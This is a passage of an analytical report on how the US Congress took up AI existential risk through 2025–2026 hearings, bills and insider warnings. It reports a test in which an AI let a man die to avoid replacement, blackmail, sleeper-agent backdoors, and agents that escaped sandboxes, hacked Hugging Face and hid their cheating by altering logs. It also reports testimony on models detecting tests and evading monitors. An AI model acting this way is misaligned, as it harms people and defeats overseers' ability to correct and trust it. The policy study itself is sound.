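| 10 | Brown (D) | Jobs and training | No |
| 11 | Nunn (R) | Cyberattacks, work with industry | No |
| 12 | Tokuda (D) | Agency budgets, companies' duties, loss of control | Yes, but no witness had time to answer |
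| 13 | Moran (R) | Energy, automated AI research | Yes |
| 14 | Khanna (D) | Mandatory testing, jobs | No |

Raja Krishnamoorthi asked Clark about an experiment Anthropic had just published, in which an AI called Alex learned that a man named Kyle wanted to replace it. He asked Clark to confirm that Alex, given the chance to let Kyle die, had done so to save itself. Clark began to explain that Anthropic tests its models in extreme situations and studies what they do. Krishnamoorthi cut in with "So the answer is yes", and Clark said, "Correct."

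The exchange took less than a minute at the end of Krishnamoorthi's time. John Moolenaar, who spoke next, asked about chip smuggling. Nobody returned to AI models that turn against people until Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, spoke.

Dunn had read about Anthropic's blackmail test in Clark's newsletter and said he was disturbed by the idea that his computer might turn on him and use his banking data. He asked, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?" Clark told him not to worry, because American companies look for such behavior, publish what they find and increasingly work with government testers. Clark was more concerned about Chinese models, where the same behavior might go unreported.

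Dunn then asked whether a Chinese AI could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said that Anthropic's own research had shown how to build such a "sleeper agent", which seems harmless until a particular word or phrase triggers it. Finding one is difficult, and he estimated that checking a single model would take one of Anthropic's teams a month. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said. He next asked Mahnken what mistakes Congress might make about AGI, and Mahnken said it could regulate too little or too much.

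Clark's reassurance was weak because publishing research on a dangerous behavior tells people that it exists but doesn't stop a model from doing it. Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, supported Clark's call for more open research but made the same objection. He thought Clark had said many helpful things at the hearing but repeatedly "pulled back from the brink" when members gave him a chance to say more.

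Other answers give that complaint some support. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked Clark how Anthropic managed possible conflicts of interest, given its staff's ties to the Biden administration and to a philanthropic foundation. Clark said the company had a simple goal, to win the race and make technology people could rely on. Shontel Brown and Ro Khanna both asked what Congress should do about jobs. Clark mainly recommended collecting data, and when Khanna asked for other ideas, he said Congress had to start by collecting data. Mowshowitz pointed out that Clark's own chief executive had predicted that AI might automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

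Still, Clark had brought up the blackmail test himself in his opening statement, so he was not trying to keep Anthropic's worst results from the committee. The transcript shows what he left out of an answer, but not whether he privately feared something worse. Mowshowitz wants witnesses to warn Congress more forcefully, and he may see evasion where Clark honestly thought testing would contain the risk.

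Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, spoke after Dunn and mentioned him by name. He used Mahnken's reply about regulation to argue for federal rules and an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions. Moulton asked Beall how to begin. Beall listed three areas that needed clear American goals: nuclear stability, autonomous weapons and superintelligence, which might exceed people as far as people exceed snails. Moulton had run out of time, so he asked Clark to reply in writing.

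Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, spoke next and said that what members had heard that morning had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He took this as a reason to win the race, and first asked whether it mattered if data centers were abroad. He then asked Clark how much safety work would slow the country down. Clark compared safety work to seat belts and airbags, which had helped the car industry sell more cars, and said he saw no tradeoff between safety and speed so far. Johnson wanted to believe him but put the question to Mahnken, who said that too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow America down. He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk.

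Johnson is a useful example because he had clearly listened to the warnings. They made him more interested in AI, but he wanted to move faster. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat who spoke next, went further. He described superintelligence as the prize in an arms race that the country should pursue with the urgency of the Manhattan Project.

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked the hearing's most direct question about existential risk after spending most of her time on agency budgets and whether AI companies should help pay for power grids. She said that, based on Beall's testimony, superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats the country faced. She then asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with.

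She had no time left, so she requested written answers, and Moolenaar approved. The transcript has only a placeholder for them. Because no witness answered her question aloud, it does not count as a substantive exchange at the hearing. A less direct question asked two minutes earlier could have counted, because a witness might have had time to answer it.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, spoke next but did not mention her question. He started with energy and how to win the race. Then he said that AI systems effectively write their own rules and would soon be able to do their own research, in ways that people sometimes couldn't control. He asked how the United States could use this while keeping China from doing the same.

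Clark replied that if an AI occasionally tries blackmail, nobody would want it to design its own successor. Moran also asked Beall which red line the United States could not let China cross. Beall said the danger began when a system could take control of its own development and build its successors, and he wanted the government to test for this ability. His answer applied equally to American companies. Moran said he absolutely agreed, and then repeated that America had to win.

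Khanna came last and asked if independent checks should be mandatory for some high-risk uses of AI. Clark thought it was too early to decide, because government and industry first had to agree on the tests. When Khanna asked by when, Clark gave the committee a date it could hold him to. He said ideally within a year, since he expected very powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027.

These excerpts can make the hearing seem more focused on the danger than it was. Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who called it the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held. The July 2023 Senate hearing with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell arguably fits that description better, and Mowshowitz himself thought most of the June session was about ordinary economic and security questions. Transformer's account from the same week quotes Tokuda and Johnson at length but doesn't mention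 that Tokuda received no spoken answer or that Johnson went on to ask about data centers.

### Gallego and reasoning that people can't read

On September 30, 2026, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Gary Peters worried that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not do the same. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, challenged this reasoning. He asked why China's government, which had severely restricted the internet and social media, would suddenly let rogue AI agents "go crazy" in its tightly controlled society.

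Members had cited competition with China at many earlier hearings without anyone questioning what China would want. Gallego's point also contradicts Mahnken's suspicion that nobody in China was discussing the risks. It doesn't settle the matter, because a government that wants control can still lose it, a possibility Tokuda had raised. China might also restrict what AI agents do at home while racing to build more powerful ones.

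Gallego then turned to Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers read it for signs of trouble. Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people could no longer clearly understand. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said. The year before, researchers studying an OpenAI model had already seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that people could not fully follow.

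When asked how anyone could monitor such systems, Hobbhahn said researchers had no reliable technical solution. They could train other models to interpret the reasoning, but he called that "very brittle". His answer corrected the assumption in Gallego's question that the problem lay in the future. Liu's article arranges the hearing by theme, so it doesn't show who spoke next or whether another senator returned to unreadable reasoning.

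### What the questions changed

The clearest effect of these questions was to put answers on the record. Krishnamoorthi got Clark to confirm the result of the Kyle experiment, Khanna got a date in answer to his question, and Gallego learned that a danger he had described as lying in the future had already existed for a year. The narrow questions generally got firmer answers than the broad ones. Dunn asked "Should I be worried?" and received reassurance, and Fetterman asked about the singularity and heard a reflection on change. But the wording may not explain the difference, because the witnesses also had different reasons to speak. Hobbhahn tests other companies' models, while Altman and Clark were representing businesses.

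Answers on the record also do not always provide new information. Anthropic had published the Kyle experiment before Krishnamoorthi asked about it, and Clark had already described the blackmail test to the committee. The question mainly made a senior figure at the company acknowledge the result without the usual explanation.

It is much harder to tell whether one question leads other members to ask more. At the June 2025 hearing, members more clearly drew on witnesses than on each other. Tokuda cited Beall's testimony, Johnson repeated Beall's remark about people growing numb to headlines, and Moran referred to advice from both Beall and Clark. Moulton picked up Dunn's question, but not the part about blackmail. Beall's opening statement probably did more than any member's question to get others to discuss the subject.

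Even these links could mislead, because members prepare in advance. Krishnamoorthi had brought posters and had discussed Claude with Clark at an earlier meeting. Dunn had read Clark's newsletter. Two members may ask about loss of control because their staff read the same article, and would have done so whoever spoke first. A better test would sample many hearings at random and check whether members who speak after a question about loss of control raise it more often than those who speak before. Researchers would also need to account for speaking order, since junior members often speak late and may have different interests.

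None of the exchanges shows that a question changed what a committee did next. In June 2025, Krishnamoorthi announced his AGI Safety Act before the questioning began, and he and Moolenaar were already introducing their bill against Chinese AI that day.

At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing in May 2023, Blumenthal treated Altman's warning as a remark about jobs, and by the July hearing he was speaking of human extinction. Marcus's interruption may have helped to change his mind. But on May 30, between the two hearings, Altman and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Blumenthal himself pointed to his constituents' fears and to the July witnesses' written testimony. To credit a single exchange, a researcher would need evidence such as a staff memo or letter in which the committee gave that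 exchange as a reason for acting.

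## Attention before and after the incidents and warnings of 2026

During 2026, members of Congress went from asking an occasional question about AI destroying humanity to holding a Senate hearing with "Rogue AI" in its title. Several possible causes came close together. In July, AI agents run by OpenAI, which carry out tasks largely on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, researchers at leading AI companies said publicly that the technology might kill everyone. On November 3, voters elected the whole House and about a third of the Senate.

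### Theories of sudden attention

Political scientists have long tried to explain why Congress neglects a subject for years and then suddenly takes it up. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon drew on interviews with people in and around the federal government to describe three mostly separate processes: people come to see something as a problem, specialists work on proposals, and the political situation changes, for example through an election. A subject has the best chance of being taken up when all three come together. Kingdon called this a policy window and argued that it closes quickly, so the people who benefit from it usually have a proposal ready.

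Kingdon's theory implies that members would respond to the break-in with bills they had already written or planned, but would fail to pass them because the president and majority-party leaders opposed regulation.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described long periods of quiet broken by bursts of change. During the quiet, a small group of officials and interests controls a subject, helped by the subject's good public image. When that image worsens, new committees claim jurisdiction over part of it. Their hearings produce more bad news, which attracts more committees. Nuclear power was one of their main examples. For AI, the theory predicts a reaction out of proportion to any single event, and interest from committees that previously had little to do with AI.

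Thomas Birkland studied how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or suggests that greater harm may come. It affects a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of it at about the same time. Such events change the agenda more when organized groups are ready to use them.

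The Hugging Face break-in fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well, although it did little damage and people were alarmed mainly by what might happen next time. A researcher's resignation doesn't fit, because it harms nobody. If focusing events drove attention, attention should have jumped in July.

### April to July: before the break-in

Members were already worried at the House Oversight roundtable on April 16, where Eli Crane asked whether people were engineering their own destruction. Many brought up Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic had recently announced and limited to selected customers because it seemed able to hack banks, government agencies and large companies. According to a news account from Rep. Dave Min's office, Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's ranking Democrat, feared that Congress would do nothing and find in ten years that "the house is on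 fire". Other members asked about fake pornography, energy use and whether a model's moral judgments might stop the military from using lethal force.

At the end of April, Bernie Sanders held a panel with American and Chinese scientists. They said the greatest danger of losing control came from autonomous agents, not current chatbots, according to Citizen Portal's AI-written summary, *Researchers on Sanders panel* (2026). Citizen Portal files the session under the Senate's health and labor committee, but it was almost certainly not a formal hearing, because Sanders was in the minority and normally only the chair could schedule one. On May 13, thirty-five members signed a letter prompted by Mythos.

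Meanwhile, committees kept to more familiar subjects. On June 4, a House subcommittee on cybersecurity heard about AI agents as a new way for attackers to enter American networks (Tech Policy Press, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). A week later, the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing titled "AI and the American Dream: Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance", where Sarah Myers West testified about risks to the economy and the public (AI Now Institute, *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

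These examples show that committees gave AI plenty of time on their schedules and could fill it without making existential risk the subject. They don't rule out that someone mentioned extinction at a formal hearing in the first half of the year.

### July and August: the break-in becomes public

Members responded to OpenAI's disclosure within days. By July 23, lawmakers had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would let federal authorities halt AI models, and six House members from both parties had proposed independent security audits for the most powerful ones. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported both bills. Bills usually take longer than a few days to write, so the sponsors had probably started before the disclosure, as Kingdon would expect.

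Maria Cantwell raised the incident at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing about a week after the disclosure. She said that one of OpenAI's models had broken out of its sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and carried out a complex attack. She cited the incident when she asked Asad Ramzanali about a stronger federal system for testing AI. She also warned about AI-designed viruses and toxins, a different kind of catastrophic risk because a person would normally have to use them.

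Other committee work went on as planned. On July 29, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI and the workforce. One witness, the economist Liya Palagashvili, submitted written testimony, *AI and the American Workforce* (Palagashvili, 2026), on the evidence about jobs and the gaps in measurement. Staff arrange most hearings well ahead, so a hearing a week after an event is weak evidence of how seriously members took the event.

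On July 31, the consumer group Public Citizen published *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (Public Citizen, 2026). The group called the break-in a "historic inflection point" and asked Congress to investigate immediately.

On August 10, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican. The 19 signers, all Democrats, wanted open hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath. They cited the OpenAI break-in and three incidents in which Anthropic models had left their test environments and hacked other organizations. Anthropic had not noticed its models' incidents for months.

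Casar and colleagues called the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine" and warned of a "much larger catastrophe". They gave hospitals and banks as examples, spent a paragraph on unemployment, and did not mention extinction. The break-in had made loss of control a concrete subject for Congress, but most members still described it as a danger to computer systems.

Sanders went further on September 3. He called for a pause in advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, and said that a few technology oligarchs must not decide "the future of humanity". He referred to the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. OpenAI released a new model, Astra, the same day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. Sanders therefore had at least two recent events to react to,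 and his announcement came five days before the researchers' warnings.

### September: warnings from inside the companies

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic. He had worked in AI for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, and he gave up his Anthropic shares when he left. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two current Anthropic researchers publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and Samuel Marks said it might happen within a few years.

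By September 11, dozens of members, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described lawmakers as frantically looking for answers. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Nathaniel Moran also wanted to reduce the risks, but wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for careful policymaking.

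Congress was in recess until September 14. Members had reacted from their districts and online, so their return to Washington can't explain the sudden increase in statements that week.

Josh Hawley, who chaired a Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management, announced an investigation of OpenAI. The subcommittee was an unusual place for AI policy and the kind of new venue that Baumgartner and Jones would expect. In a letter to Sam Altman, he called OpenAI's handling of the break-in "reckless", asked 16 questions and complained that the company had removed important details from its own report. According to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), he also cited three Anthropic researchers who put the chance of AI killing all people within ten years above 10%.

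Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on September 12 urging companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. Two days later, Chuck Schumer, by then the Senate minority leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators and said, "If Trump does not act, Congress must." eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), a reprint of a report from the news agency AFP, describes these events.

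Sanders, meanwhile, had invited senators of both parties to a private one-hour briefing on September 16. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI; Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the break-in. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) quoted his letter to colleagues, in which he pointed to Coxon's post and the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity". Private briefings leave no transcript to count, though few hearing invitations have been so direct about the subject.

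On September 23, Sanders and Greg Casar released their bill. Besides banning superintelligence, it would pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of AI companies supported the bill. One of them, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the current path. The bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

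### Why others held back

Republican leaders opposed emergency action. Johnson told CNN on September 13 that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Two days later he said fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to. The House had four working days left before the election, and Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centers.

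President Donald Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also wrote that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. A Republican who wanted new rules therefore had to contradict the president seven weeks before an election.

Senators were less dismissive but discussed the subject little. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Republican, saw no proposal likely to get a vote in the time left. Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, rejected the word "hoax", but he wanted the industry to write the first rules and Congress to enact some of them later.

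Some Democrats were skeptical too. A ranking member who spoke to Solender anonymously said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who bring such extreme predictions to Congress usually damage their own credibility. Discounting such people is a reasonable rule for someone who hears alarming claims from many lobbyists and has no time to check them. It is hard to apply to Coxon's post, though, because he claimed both that AI researchers fear extinction and that their fear is justified. Two of his former colleagues confirmed the first claim, which is easy to check, but the researchers' sincerity doesn't show whether the second is true.

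The same lawmaker supported a select committee on AI, a temporary panel that a chamber sets up for a particular subject. The lawmaker said it would be a waste for staff to learn so much about AI when that panel could "do that work for me". Some support for new AI institutions may therefore come from members who want to spend less time on the subject.

Prior (2026) reported in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts* that other Republicans distrusted the companies' motives. A company may call its product dangerous to make it sound powerful, or because it expects to influence the rules and can afford to follow them. Trump asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

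There was some reason for suspicion. On September 9, the day after Coxon's post, OpenAI emailed congressional offices and urged them to pass safety legislation. It was also the strongest supporter of a bill under negotiation in the Senate, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the negotiations would let the industry police itself. The suspicion is much less convincing in the case of Coxon, who gave up valuable shares to criticize the companies.

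The negotiators were Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who led the Senate majority. Unnamed sources told the news site Semafor that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motivation (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Aides said, however, that the bill built on one Thune and Klobuchar had already moved through committee in the previous Congress, so the effort began before Coxon resigned, though his resignation may have revived it.

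One idea in the Senate talks was a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask AI developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). By September 16, the window for passing anything before the election was "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might not even introduce a bill before the election.

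### The "Rogue AI" hearing of September 30

Hawley's subcommittee met on September 30 for "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The day before, Trump and Johnson had met privately with AI executives at the White House. The executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding".

Hawley said Altman had declined his invitation. OpenAI replied that the invitation had arrived only on Friday, five days before the hearing, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members in recent weeks. But Hawley and the signers of the August letter wanted executives to testify under oath and on the public record, which doesn't happen in private meetings.

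Hawley focused mainly on who should pay for the damage when an agent attacks someone. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. He planned a bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to people who use an agent to commit crimes. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the ranking Democrat, worried that many incidents never became public, so nobody knew how common they were. He said voluntary promises from companies were not enough.

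Chris Painter, president of METR, spoke first about the break-in. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had investigated the incident. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking skills. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days hiding the cheating, partly by interfering with logs. Painter told senators that the attack was "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal", according to Liu.

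This was probably the most useful testimony for members who distrusted predictions, because Painter could describe agents that had deceived the people in charge of them and damaged a real company. Witnesses at earlier hearings had described what an AI did in an artificial scenario, such as the Anthropic test involving blackmail. The incident is evidence that people can temporarily lose control of agents, but much weaker evidence that this could end in extinction.

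Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the recent incidents "our warning shots." He said that models were already scheming to deceive people, and that AI was improving faster than the tools for monitoring it. He thought leading companies might fully automate AI research within two years. He recommended independent testing throughout a model's development, including when companies use it only internally. He also wanted developers to preserve people's ability to read a model's reasoning, the subject of his exchange with Ruben Gallego.

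Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, explained how people might permanently lose control. He published his spoken statement as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). He said AI already wrote almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which were trying to automate the rest of the research. He gave them about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. If they did, he said, people would be like a board of directors for a company staffed entirely by AI, and would depend on AI to explain what was happening.

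He gave several reasons why dangerous behavior would become harder to notice. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how they will act elsewhere. Their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. They are also becoming better at hacking than any person, and might alter the records that would expose them. He noted that the agents in the break-in had received some alignment training and had reasonable scores on alignment tests.

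Kokotajlo asked for much more openness. OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had allowed it six days on the premises. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other dinosaur escapes. He also wanted companies to use perhaps 10% of their computing power for AI research, down from roughly half by recent estimates. He thought the government should intervene because the executives had agreed to slow down but had not yet meaningfully done so.

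His proposal to redirect computing power was the most clearly aimed at existential risk and the hardest to reconcile with winning a race against China. The other witnesses proposed measures that members could support without believing in superintelligence.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that people harmed by AI agents could already sue under state laws on negligence and defective products. Federal rules against unfair and deceptive business practices might also apply. Criminal law would be harder to use because prosecutors often have to prove intent, a standard written for people. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability, which would make developers pay for certain serious harms even if nobody could prove carelessness. His proposal goes further than Hawley's plan, which would require proof of recklessness.

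Liability works well for the break-in, where an identifiable company suffered identifiable damage, but poorly for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. A developer could also have too little financial reason to prevent a disaster if it expected the damage to far exceed what it could pay.

Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, described an attempted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI guided the attacker toward the systems that ran the plant and quickly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said AI was mostly "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry", and that many small American utilities lacked the staff and money to watch their networks. Such attacks are a serious danger, but they involve people misusing AI rather than losing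 control of it.

The senators divided much as their parties had all month. Democrats wanted mandatory standards and safety reviews. Richard Blumenthal promoted the testing bill he had introduced with Hawley the year before. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans returned to the subject of China. Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly said that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life". Ashley Moody, also from Florida, spoke about fraud and harm to children, but she also asked about transparency and reporting incidents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

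This counts as a dedicated hearing only on a loose reading of the term, because its stated concern was attacks on the country and much of the discussion was about lawsuits and cybersecurity. It still came closer than any of the earlier hearings compared here. Its title mentioned AI agents that go out of control, which no hearing title from 2023 to 2025 had done. The news reports quote or describe eight senators, four from each party, whereas five had attended the July 2023 hearing at which Blumenthal named human extinction.

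Kokotajlo's spoken statement is almost entirely about losing control of superhuman AI, but it contains neither "existential" nor "extinction", so a word search could easily miss it.

### October to December

The House was in recess until after the election, so members had little opportunity to hold new hearings in October, but lawmakers kept making proposals. Early that month, Cantwell published a framework for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks on the same day that a House Democrat offered a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

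Democrats won the House on November 3 (ABC News, *Democrats take the House. Here's what they plan to investigate*, 2026), and they also won the Senate. When the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, they will choose the chairs, set the schedules and control subpoenas. Cantwell would ordinarily take over the Commerce Committee from Cruz. She was not part of his talks with Klobuchar and Thune, and she opposed a light approach to regulation. The talks had stalled before the election, in which Republicans lost the majority that Cruz and Thune's positions depended on.

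The most important proposal for future hearings is a select committee on AI. Gallego suggested one in September. The main supporters in the House were Democrats Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, had not decided by mid-September but was reportedly open to it. Existing committees may resist because a new panel would take over some of their work. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the think tank Center for American Progress proposed a panel drawn from both chambers, specifically because of the danger from automated AI research.

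A select committee on AI could change how often Congress hears about existential risk even if members' opinions stayed the same, because its hearings would all have to be about AI, while most current committees have to fit AI in among other subjects. But the June 2025 hearing of the House select committee on China shows that such a committee tends to interpret new dangers through its assigned subject. The effect would therefore depend heavily on whether the House defined the new committee's task as safety, jobs or competition.

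Lieu also gained influence when House Democrats chose him for their new leadership team on November 18 (Williams, 2026, *House Democrats Select New Leadership Team for 2027*). He had sponsored the kill switch bill with Moran and said that if people could not turn off rogue AI, they might as well go to an island and "wait for the apocalypse".

However, other investigations may leave less time for AI danger. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists what members said they planned to examine. As of November 24, its ten categories included AI companies, chips, data centers, surveillance and Elon Musk's businesses. None was specifically for loss of control, though it could come up under AI companies. In the latest entry, Jeffries promised to investigate the chip company Nvidia and the Commerce Department for alleged corruption.

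### Incidents, insiders or the election

The members' own explanations are the most direct evidence about timing.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Event or reason cited |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Cantwell asks about federal testing | The break-in |
| August 10 | House Democrats request hearings | Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, job losses |
| September 3 | Sanders calls for a ban on superintelligence | The break-in, company leaders' admissions |
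| September 9 | Sanders invites senators to a briefing | Coxon's post, a "recent incident" |
| September 10 | Hawley investigates OpenAI | The break-in, Anthropic researchers' warnings |
| September 10 | Report of renewed talks on a Senate bill | Coxon's resignation, according to unnamed sources |
| September 15 | Hawley and Blumenthal ask for a vote on their bill | Attacks by rogue agents |

The incidents most plausibly started the process. They prompted questions, bills and a request for hearings before Coxon said anything, and they gave Hawley's subcommittee something specific to investigate. Hawley and Blumenthal still relied on them after the researchers' warnings. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they told Senate leaders that the attacks had removed "lingering doubts" about what agents could do to computer systems.

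The incidents are a weaker explanation for how members talked in September. For about seven weeks after the disclosure, most of them discussed the break-in as a problem of hacking and oversight, with Sanders as the main exception. Explicit talk of human extinction became common only in the week of Coxon's post. The insiders' warnings are the best explanation for that change. They may also have led members to see the break-in as an early sign of something worse rather than as a security failure.

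Former employees of AI companies warned Congress at a Senate hearing in September 2024, but the reaction was far smaller than in 2026. The break-in alone also drew a smaller response than the break-in and the warnings together. These comparisons suggest that the break-in and the warnings each made the other more persuasive, but they do not establish it, because AI was far more capable in 2026, and Amodei, Altman and Musk supported a slowdown within days of Coxon's post.

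New information about the break-in also kept coming out. Hawley said he was opening his investigation because of findings in a report OpenAI had recently released. He might have done so in September even if Coxon had kept his job. The incidents and the insiders' warnings each came on several dates, so it is difficult to separate their effects by timing.

The election explains the timing least well, because its date had been known for years and statements multiplied on September 8 rather than two weeks earlier. Hawley, Sanders, Blumenthal and Gallego were not on the ballot in 2026. They could still have been thinking of their parties or of higher office, and Foster said that voters at home often named AI as their top concern. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), Sanders said after the vote that AI had become a major campaign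 issue around the country.

The election helps explain how members acted on their concern. Because of it, the House went home after four days of work, Republicans had a reason not to challenge Trump, and Democrats could promise action in 2027, when they might be in charge. Park found that members grandstand more when the other party controls the whole government, as Republicans did in 2026, but nobody has applied her measure to these statements.

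Birkland's idea of a focusing event explains the response in July but not the larger one in September. Baumgartner and Jones's theory explains the second response better, because a worsening image of AI spread from researchers to executives to a disaster management subcommittee. Kingdon's account best explains why so much attention produced no new law before the election. Members had identified a problem and had plenty of bills, but they lacked support from the people who controlled the schedule.

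All of these theories are easier to fit to events afterward than to test in advance. A stricter test would count members' statements each week from June to December, separate those about hacking from those about extinction, and compare members who faced voters in 2026 with those who did not. If extinction disappears from hearings in 2027 once news coverage shifts to other subjects, the burst of attention in September 2026 will look like the one in 2023, which had largely faded by the time Cruz held his hearing on winning the AI race.

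## Databases of members' statements: who takes the risk seriously

In 2026, two writers on LessWrong, a web forum where many people worry about AI and extinction, tried to rate every member of Congress by their statements about AI. In January, *What Washington Says About AGI* (Roe, 2026) found roughly 20 members who took the prospect of AGI seriously. In November, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counted 162 who took catastrophic risk seriously. The two totals can't show whether concern grew about eightfold, because Roe and Amram counted different things in different Congresses, although the events of that summer and fall make such growth easy to believe.

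### Two sets of ratings

Roe had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for each sitting member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how much competition with China drove their views. Roe plotted the scores against members' ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that follows Congress. The project cost a few hundred dollars, and Roe published the quotations, Claude's notes and the code.

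A language model may score the same statements differently each time. To reduce this noise, Roe averaged all the scores that GPT-4o might have given, weighting each by its probability. If the model gave a 60% chance to a score of 90 and a 40% chance to a score of 30, the member received 66. This makes the scores steadier but harder to interpret, because a 66 could describe either a moderately worried member or one whose statements the model might score high or low.

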